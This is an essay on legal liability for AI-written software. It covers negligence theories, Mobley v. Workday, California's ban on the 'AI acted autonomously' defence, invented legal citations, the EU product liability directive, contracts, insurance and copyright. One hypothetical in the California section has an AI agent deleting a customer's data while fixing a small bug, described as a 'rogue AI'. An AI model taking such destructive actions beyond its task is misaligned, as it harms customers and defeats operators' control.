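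Some scholars would instead make AI systems legal persons. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's reply that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders. Courts can find, question and replace those people, but an AI agent may have nobody in that position. Legal personhood would also do little for the patient if the AI had no money to pay damages.

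An awkward consequence of the tool view is that the company could reduce its liability by replacing its programmers with the agent, even if the code got no better. Suppose the company tests the app thoroughly, including for travel, and the engineer spends a week on her review, but the code still contains a fault that a careful programmer would not have written. The company pays if an employee wrote the code, but if the agent wrote the same lines, nobody was careless and the patient gets nothing in negligence.

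### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that using an AI in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. They compare an AI system to an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on behalf of another. Unlike a human agent, the AI has no intentions, and many legal rules depend on intentions. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a test that makes no sense for a language model.

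Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI system intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the people behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. They argue that courts consider a defendant's state of mind partly to protect human freedom, since people who fear liability for honest mistakes may stop speaking, and that an AI system has no such freedom to protect. The people behind it could be liable for what it does on their behalf, for supervising or training it carelessly, or for offering others a system with foreseeable risks.

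How much this helps the patient depends on how one reads Ayres and Balkin. In places they ask only whether people took reasonable care, which leaves her in the same position as under the tool view. But their objection to a reduced duty suggests a stricter rule, under which a court would compare the agent's code with what a careful programmer would have written. If the code fell short, the company would pay, as it would for an employee. The product manager and the engineer would still answer only for their own carelessness, because vicarious liability falls on the employer and not on a supervisor. The engineer would then be less likely to become the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

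Ayres and Balkin's treatment of defamation counts against the strict reading. They prefer to ask whether a language model's designers were careless, as with a badly designed product. They refuse to compare the model to a careless journalist, because journalists investigate before they publish and models "do not work this way". The medicine company could object to a comparison with programmers on the same grounds, but that objection has weakened since 2024, because coding agents now read documentation and run tests much as programmers do.

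Their standard for users would also change as AI improves. They thought that users of 2024 models had to take reasonable steps to verify the output, but that some future models might make so few errors that people could reasonably rely on them. An engineer might then be entitled to approve routine code after a brief look, if she had good evidence that the agent was reliable at that kind of work.

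In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also avoid giving AI legal personhood, but they would use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they would attribute that conduct to people or institutions such as developers, deployers and users. Their approach could matter a great deal in a fraud case, but it would hardly affect the patient, because negligence doesn't require intent.

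### The supplier as the agent

Chang instead treats the company that supplies the AI as the agent, and the customer that hands a decision over to it as the principal. His main example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

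American laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, but she allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its software put protected groups at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. He alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". Lin said that the supplier of a spreadsheet would not be an agent if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40.

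An agent must normally be subject to the principal's control, but an employer can't inspect how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, and employers can switch off features, audit results, override rejections or end the contract. For software that only makes recommendations, he would look at what recruiters do with them. If recruiters almost never override the software, its supplier has in effect made the decision. The supplier of a plain candidate database would not be an agent, nor would the publisher of an open model that an employer runs itself.

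The case has moved slowly and is still at an early stage. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

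On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of applicants claiming age discrimination and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the group. Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

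Chang's theory is harder to apply to the medicine app. Discrimination law makes an employer's agent directly liable, but in negligence the coding agent's provider would normally be liable only if it had been careless itself. His test might still help to show that the provider, as well as the company, had taken on the job of getting the code right. The engineer's four-minute approval looks like the rubber stamp he describes. But then the provider would be more likely to be liable when its customers reviewed code less carefully, although it has no say in how long they spend on a review. That seems fairer in recruitment, where a supplier may advertise how much of the recruiters' time its product saves.

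Applied to the patient's negligence claim, the three accounts would make these parties pay:

| What went wrong | Tool | Ayres and Balkin, read strictly | Chang, extended to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product manager should have thought of travel | The company | The company | The company |
| The engineer approved a fault that a proper review would have caught | The company | The company | The company, possibly with the provider |
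| Both were careful, but the agent made a mistake that a careful programmer would have avoided | Nobody | The company | Nobody |

The careless employee could also be personally liable. The choice of theory matters most when everyone at the company was careful. In that case, the strict reading of Ayres and Balkin seems best. Employers already pay for harm caused by careless employees, even when the employers did nothing wrong, and a company that saves money by using an agent can insure against the agent's mistakes. The strict reading needs a limit, though, because few people would make a company pay for an undetectable fault in its compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Lin's distinction between rote work and taking part in decisions might mark that limit, but she drew it for a different purpose. Courts also do not seem to have adopted the strict reading for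 negligence.

### The defence that California removed

Since January 2026, California has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the claimant alleges. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. It covers the coding agent's provider, a firm that adapts the model and the company that used it, and probably the product manager and the engineer as well.

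The ban didn't take much away from defendants. The Assembly committee called the defence theoretical and thought it unlikely to succeed, and the Senate committee found no example of a defendant who had won with it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would go further and exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators then added a subsection that lets defendants present:

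- any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability
- evidence that another person or company was partly at fault

The opposition ended after the Senate's amendments, according to a letter from the Children’s Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors.

The medicine company therefore can't argue that the agent acted on its own. It can argue that a reasonable review would have missed the fault, that the volunteers' library returned the wrong day, or that the patient should have counted her tablets. It can probably also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to the argument the statute forbids. An earlier legislative analysis, quoted by the Assembly committee, said the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the added subsection seems to allow much of that argument.

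Section 1714.46 doesn't make anyone liable either. The patient still has to prove every element of negligence. The Children's Advocacy Institute compares the rule to a dog-bite case in which a negligent owner can't blame the dog, but the claimant must first show that the owner was negligent.

Section 1714.46 could matter more if courts began to treat AI agents like employees. An employer can escape vicarious liability if the employee was acting outside the scope of the job, and the Assembly committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would try the same argument. A company whose agent deleted a customer's data while fixing a small bug might well make that argument, but the section would probably bar it. As of December 2026, no court appears to have applied the section.

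Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. Since 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination cannot use its automated hiring tool as a defence, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. But a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. California's section doesn't mention testing, though a defendant in a negligence case could offer its tests as evidence of reasonable care.

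### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Judges have ruled on lawyers' use of AI far more often than on programmers' use of it. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and a lawyer who cites an invented decision has usually not made that inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the first such cases, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

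The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill's blog.

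The count of 2,184 includes people who represented themselves, and judges don't impose a penalty every time, so it is not a count of punished lawyers. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also describes the count as a work in progress that leaves out fake citations with no link to AI. The rise shows that penalties have not stopped AI-generated fake citations, but it can't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful, because many more of them now use AI and their opponents know to check.

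People who use specialised legal software still need to check its output. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that research tools built to retrieve real sources hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The library also describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

A fine punishes a lawyer for failing in a duty to the court but doesn't compensate the client. A client who lost because the lawyer cited invented cases would have to sue for negligence and show that a properly researched filing would probably have led to a better result.

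Judges in these cases treat AI as a tool and the signer as fully responsible. The rulings support the idea that whoever signs must check, but they give little guidance on how much checking of code is reasonable for an engineer. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, so the burden of precaution in Hand's formula is tiny, while checking thousands of lines of code may take days and still miss the fault.

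### Carelessness in AI-written code

No court appears to have decided whether a company is negligent if it releases AI-written code after too little review. That isn't very surprising, since coding agents are new, many software disputes fall under contracts that limit liability, and companies can settle disputes that would embarrass them. An injured person may also not know that an agent wrote the code. Experts quoted by Claims Journal say there are few lawsuits over AI in hiring for the same reason.

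A court would probably start with what careful developers do. The patient's lawyers could cite the Linux kernel's rule that a human must review all AI-generated code, or the company's own review policy if the engineer had ignored it. The pull request record would show when the agent submitted the change and when she approved it. Amazon's decision to require peer review after the Kiro outage would be harder for a claimant to use against Amazon, because American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

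A company that approves large changes in four minutes couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors do the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a storm sank two barges whose tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

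The patient's best claim is therefore ordinary negligence. The company sold a medicine reminder without testing it in another time zone, which would be careless whoever wrote the code. She wouldn't need to show what the agent did or why, and the engineer's four minutes would hardly matter. If the company had run that test and others like it and still missed the fault, she would probably lose in negligence and would need a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness.

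## Product liability for software and design files made with AI

EU law now gives a patient who can't prove carelessness a claim based on strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, however careful they were, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Each member state has to write the new directive into its own law.

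The new rules cover products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December. The old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

The change affects very small businesses as well as large ones. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant, builds his own software with Claude Code and plans to let other people test one of his apps this month. He argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build software. A one-person business that describes an app to an AI agent and sells the result is the app's manufacturer under the directive.

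### Which software and files count as products

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's own device or is provided over the internet as a service, but it excludes information, which its preamble says includes e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software". If a programmer publishes on her blog the source code of an AI-written routine for calculating doses, and it contains an error, nobody can bring a product claim against her for the code. A company that builds the routine into an app and sells it is liable for what the running app does.

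The directive makes an exception for digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a 3D printer, lathe or mill needs to make an object automatically, and treats them as products. If a design studio has an AI tool draw a bicycle handlebar and sells the printable file, the studio is liable to a cyclist whose handlebar snaps because of a flaw in the file.

Ruth Adeyemi's structural drawing is probably not a product, because people read it and decide what to build. Anyone hurt by a weak floor would have to rely on other law, such as professional negligence. But if her design tool also produced a file that controlled the steel fabricator's saw, and the file contained the same mistake, that file would be a product. This distinction is easy to apply, but it is hard to justify in a case like hers, where the same error leads to the same injury.

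### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. The medicine company had its app made and sold it under its own brand, so it can't avoid liability by arguing that an agent wrote the app.

A component is any item, tangible or intangible, built into a product or connected to it. It can also be a digital service that the product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation device. The product's manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it built in or agreed to. The component's manufacturer is liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

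People also become a product's manufacturer if they modify it substantially, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supply it to others. Januschewsky concludes that anyone who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and gives it to customers should expect to be treated as the manufacturer, which seems right. Januschewsky also tells businesses that they do not become manufacturers by using AI internally. That is true of a tax adviser who drafts letters with a chatbot, but it may mislead a business that builds its own tools. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive applies when a business first puts such a product into service. A warehouse that has an AI agent write the program that steers its forklifts could be strictly liable if one of them hits a visitor.

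If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if no responsible party in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader it controls, was supplying the product.

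### Open-source authors and the companies that use their code

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The volunteers who wrote the medicine app's date library are therefore not liable to the patient, even if the library returned the wrong day. The company is liable because it integrated the library into a product and sold it.

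Free software can still be commercial. The directive covers products that businesses give away, and it covers open-source software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Publishing code in an open repository does not in itself count as commercial supply, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt. A free tool on a company's website is harder to classify. Januschewsky isn't certain but thinks the business setting would matter more than the price, and the directive's wording supports that view.

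The exemption gives companies a reason to know which libraries their agents have chosen. An agent can add a dozen libraries to a project in an afternoon. The company is then strictly liable for all of them and cannot recover anything from their developers under the directive.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, divides responsibility in a similar way. It does not cover non-commercial open-source software. A foundation or company that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, but is not its manufacturer, is a "steward". Stewards have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with regulators, and do not face the Act's fines. Manufacturers must take care when choosing components and must report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainers.

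Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

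### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public can expect, not what the buyer hoped for or what the manufacturer intended. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the needs of the people it is meant for
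- its effect in combination with other products
- its ability to go on learning after it is sold
- whether it failed to prevent the harm it was designed to prevent

A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. If the medicine company had written "do not rely on this app when travelling" in its terms, a court could still find the app defective, because patients travel and need their reminders to work. On the other hand, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

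The directive addresses Matthias's responsibility gap for machines that learn. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Nobody has to show that the manufacturer could have predicted the behaviour. The maker of Matthias's elevator would be liable if the elevator injured a passenger. But the executive stranded by the elevator would get no compensation for missing a meeting, because the directive does not cover that kind of damage.

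Manufacturers usually have a defence if the defect probably arose after the product left their control. Software makers can seldom use it, because they keep control as long as they can supply updates. If the app had handled travel correctly in January and an agent's update broke it in March, the company would be liable for the update. It would also be liable for harm caused by failing to supply an update the app needed to stay safe.

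### Which losses count

Only people can claim, not companies. They can claim for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they use the data professionally. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, presents the claim for lost data as a notable change for German consumers. Someone whose AI agent deletes ten years of family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but would normally have no loss to claim for if they had a backup.

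The old threshold for property damage, €500, has gone. National law may not cap what a manufacturer owes.

Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own for a product liability claim. The customers affected by Amazon's Kiro outage would have had no such claim, nor would Derek Mobley for his rejected job applications. Claims for these harms depend on other laws, which often require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that Parliament's centrist parties were divided on bringing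 such rules back.

### How the directive helps claimants prove a defect

A claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard for someone who has never seen the code, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

First, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. For AI-written software, the evidence might include the specification, the agent's logs, the test results and the record of who approved what. The court can require the company to present it in an easily understood form, so 40,000 lines of raw logs might not be enough.

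Second, the court must presume some facts unless the company disproves them:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
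| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is aimed partly at AI. A claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. Businesses are worried about how courts will apply these rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

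This help matters most when an AI system runs inside the product and behaves differently each time. Software that an agent wrote before the sale is often easier to examine, because an expert can set a phone to New York time and watch the fault occur, with little need to know how the code was written.

### The patient's claim for €100,000

Suppose a company in Lyon sells the medicine app in January 2027, and the double dose puts the patient in hospital. She loses €55,000 in earnings, pays €30,000 for treatment and care, and claims €15,000 for pain and suffering. The directive guarantees compensation for the first two. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, and French courts award it.

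Her claim also depends on France adopting the directive, which it hadn't done by August. If France is late, she can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but a French court would have to interpret existing product liability law in line with it as far as possible. What follows assumes that France has adopted the directive word for word.

She must first prove that the app was defective. Her phone shows Monday's tablet logged under Tuesday, followed by a reminder to take it again. Travel is a foreseeable use, patients depend on accurate reminders, and the app exists partly to prevent mistakes with medicine. A court might even regard the second reminder as an obvious malfunction and so presume the defect. She would then need medical evidence that the second tablet made her ill. If overdoses of that drug typically cause her symptoms, the court would presume that the tablet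 caused them.

The company could try to prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That defence would fail here even if the company didn't know about the defect, because the $800 travel test would have revealed it. The company could have more success arguing that the patient was partly at fault because she didn't count her tablets. If the court agreed and reduced her compensation by a tenth, she would receive €90,000.

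The following table shows whom she could sue under the directive and from whom the company could recover part of the €90,000.

| Party | Can the patient sue it? | Can the company recover from it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes, for the full amount | – |
| The volunteers who wrote the date library | No | No |
| The coding agent's provider | Only if the agent's code is a component or the agent itself is a defective product | Possibly, but their contract may limit the amount |
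| The engineer and the product manager | Probably not, since they did not put the app on the market | Rarely, because employment law usually protects employees |
| The app store | No, as long as it can identify the company | No |

She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the app went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

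If a small software firm had sold the company the date library, the patient could have sued that firm as well. The company could have tried to recover any damages it paid from the firm, unless their contract waived that right. The directive expressly allows such waivers for firms that had fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million when they supplied the component. A waiver does not affect the patient's own claim.

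Under the directive, she wins even if everyone at the company was careful, regardless of whether an employee or an AI agent wrote the faulty line. The company therefore can't reduce its liability for injuries by replacing its programmers with AI agents.

### Is a coding agent's code a component?

The coding agent is software, so its provider is the manufacturer of the agent. The law is unsettled on whether the provider is also the manufacturer of a component in the medicine app, and no court has yet had to decide.

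A provider would argue that the agent is a tool and never became part of the app, just as a lathe doesn't become part of the bolts it cuts. It would add that it did not know what the company was building, and that the company decided what to accept and how to test it. It could also point out that it delivered source code, which the directive treats as information. Finally, writing code on request might be a service, even if a machine does it, and the directive doesn't apply to services as such.

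The patient would answer that her complaint concerns the code, not the agent. The code is an intangible item that the provider's system produced and the company integrated into the app. A software firm that wrote the same module for the company would be a component manufacturer, and it is hard to see why using a machine should put the provider in a better position. The point about source code may not help the provider much either. Under the preamble, a component must itself be a product if someone adds it outside the main manufacturer's control, which suggests that a component need not be a product if the main manufacturer integrates it.

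She could also argue that the agent is itself a defective product and that its defect harmed her through the app. This looks harder to prove. Everyone who uses coding agents knows they make mistakes, so one mistake would hardly show that an agent lacks the safety people can expect. Her case would be stronger if the agent had mishandled time zones in thousands of programs, long after users had reported the problem.

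The component argument seems the stronger one when an agent delivers a whole working module from a short description, but it is weaker when a programmer accepts a suggested line and writes the rest herself. It is perhaps strongest for design files. If a shopkeeper asks an AI service for a shelf bracket design and the service returns a file ready for 3D printing, the file is plainly a product, and the provider has supplied it commercially.

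Even if agents' code were treated as a component, providers wouldn't be liable for every defect. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions it received. The provider could use this defence if the product manager's specification didn't mention travel, but the defence would fail if the specification required the app to work across time zones and the agent called the library incorrectly. Since liability could depend on the specification, a company that wants to recover its losses from its provider should keep an exact copy of what it asked for.

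The law is less uncertain about AI that runs inside the finished product. If the medicine app sent patients' questions about doses to the provider's model and displayed the answers, the model would be a service that the app needed for one of its functions. Because the company chose to connect it, both the company and the provider could be liable for a dangerous answer.

### Where the directive has become national law

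At least four of the 27 member states have adopted laws to implement the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three in August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five had made no visible progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament. Other states may also have adopted laws during the autumn.

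States are not supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient, but the directive leaves them some choices. The main one is whether manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Germany allows this defence in most cases, while Finland does not intend to. A patient harmed by an undiscoverable fault could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, which the directive does not clearly permit.

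Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, found in August that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the rule on waivers for small software firms. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

### American law on software as a product

The United States has no general federal law of product liability. State courts developed strict liability mainly for physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

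Courts have long distinguished malfunctioning things from misleading ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guidebook to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court considered a risk score that judges used to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The court regarded the score as information and guidance and refused to treat it as a product under New Jersey law.

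More recent decisions look at the feature that allegedly caused the harm. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, examined features such as parental controls separately and refused to decide whether social media platforms as a whole were products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway allowed product claims about the app's design to proceed, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

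The American patient's complaint resembles a design claim, because the app mixed up two clocks. The company could reply that a reminder is only information, not a product. That reply seems weak, since the patient isn't disputing the app's advice about medicine, but the outcome could vary by state. Even if the app is a product, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Such a design is easy to show for a time-zone fault. For subtler faults, this test makes strict liability look a lot like negligence.

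Two federal bills introduced in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It more clearly covers harm caused by an AI system than harm caused by ordinary software that an AI wrote. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and engineers use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain information about them. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

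### How contracts move the loss

The directive forbids any contract or national law that limits or excludes liability to the injured person, so a company's terms of sale can't block the patient's claim. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a disclaimer against someone physically injured by a new product, but this rule only helps the patient if the courts accept that software is a product.

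Businesses have much more freedom to divide the loss between themselves. Under their standard terms, AI providers typically give customers whatever rights exist in the output, but don't guarantee its accuracy and make customers responsible for checking it. Providers also often cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the medicine company paid €6,000 in fees and the cap is valid, it could recover at most €6,000 of the €90,000 from the provider, even if the agent alone caused the loss. National law may override such a cap, for example if the provider was grossly negligent.

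Nissenbaum criticised companies for "ownership without liability". The provider is at least more consistent, because it gives up ownership of the output along with nearly all the liability for it. But the customer takes on that liability without much ability to improve the agent.

Providers offer more protection against copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants, and to pay any resulting damages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made similar promises within a few months. These promises, called indemnities, normally require customers to leave the provider's filters on and not to try to produce infringing material. Free users usually get no protection.

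The provider might therefore have to pay the copyright owner if the medicine app contained sixty lines that a model had memorised from someone else's program, but the indemnity would not apply if those lines caused a patient to be poisoned. One explanation is that providers can estimate the copyright risk, because they choose the training data and can filter out copied passages, but they can't know whether a customer will use the code in a game or a medical device. That is a reasonable basis for charging medical companies more or limiting the indemnity, but it doesn't explain why almost no provider accepts any of the risk of injury.

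### What insurance covers

Most companies would expect their insurer to pay an injured patient. General liability policies cover injuries to other people, and few used to mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI, including one specifically for products. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy.

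It isn't obvious how these exclusions apply to ordinary software that an agent wrote. The medicine app generates nothing while the patient uses it, but an insurer could argue that her injury arose from generative AI because an agent wrote the faulty line. If a court accepted that, the company would have to pay the €90,000 itself, less the €6,000 it might recover from the provider. A small company might go bankrupt instead, and the patient could get nothing. The directive allows but does not require states to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

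Some insurers see AI risk as a business opportunity. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began to offer cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI systems perform worse than expected. Such insurers may require testing before they sell a policy, which could do more for patients than a contract clause that assigns liability. It is unknown whether enough companies will be able to buy cover at a reasonable price. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030, and the evaluation must examine the availability of product liability insurance.

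Exclusions also give companies a new reason to hide their use of AI. If an insurer covers faults in code written by an employee but not in code written by an agent, a company is better off with no record of which one wrote the code. The directive's disclosure rules only partly offset this incentive, because a company that withholds its logs risks a presumption that its product was defective, but a company that never kept logs has none to withhold.

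## Who owns AI-implemented work under copyright and patent law

To win an American copyright case, a company has to show that a person wrote the parts of its program that a competitor copied. That will be hard if it kept no record of which lines an agent wrote, although having no record may help it with its insurer. Inventorship under patent law depends on who thought of the invention, not who built it. A person who tells an AI system exactly what to make can therefore be an inventor without being an author.

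### Expression and conception

Copyright protects the particular words, lines or code that express an idea, but not the idea itself. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers which tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data, but she wrote none of the code. A US appeals court held that she was not an author. The product manager who specified the medicine app did much the same, except that an AI agent wrote the code.

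The author of a work is the person who decided on its expression, even if someone else did the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail while it combined them. An appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only carried out his expression mechanically.

In patent law, inventorship depends on conception, which American courts define as having "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a drug company's scientists had the idea of using the compound AZT against HIV, and government scientists ran the tests showing that it worked against the virus in human cells. For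 five of the six patents in dispute, the court held that the government scientists were not inventors, because they had only confirmed a finished idea.

If an engineer works out every part of a new valve and has an AI tool draw it, she is the valve's inventor, though she may not be the author of the drawing.

### Thaler's picture

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether a machine could be an author by applying to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused his application.

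In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal and held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

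Thaler had described the picture as made autonomously, so the ruling did not settle how much a person must contribute to count as the author, which most people who use AI need to know.

### Prompts, selection and editing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, "given current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

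One of the Office's examples was an AI-generated image of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression. The model also added a human hand that the user hadn't requested. The Office rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

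People can still own part of a work they made with AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's announcement *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) lists situations in which a human's own work is perceptible in the AI's output, or a human creatively arranges or modifies that output. An illustrator who has a model colour her sketch keeps the copyright in her drawing. Someone who arranges AI-made pictures into a comic can own the arrangement but not the individual pictures.

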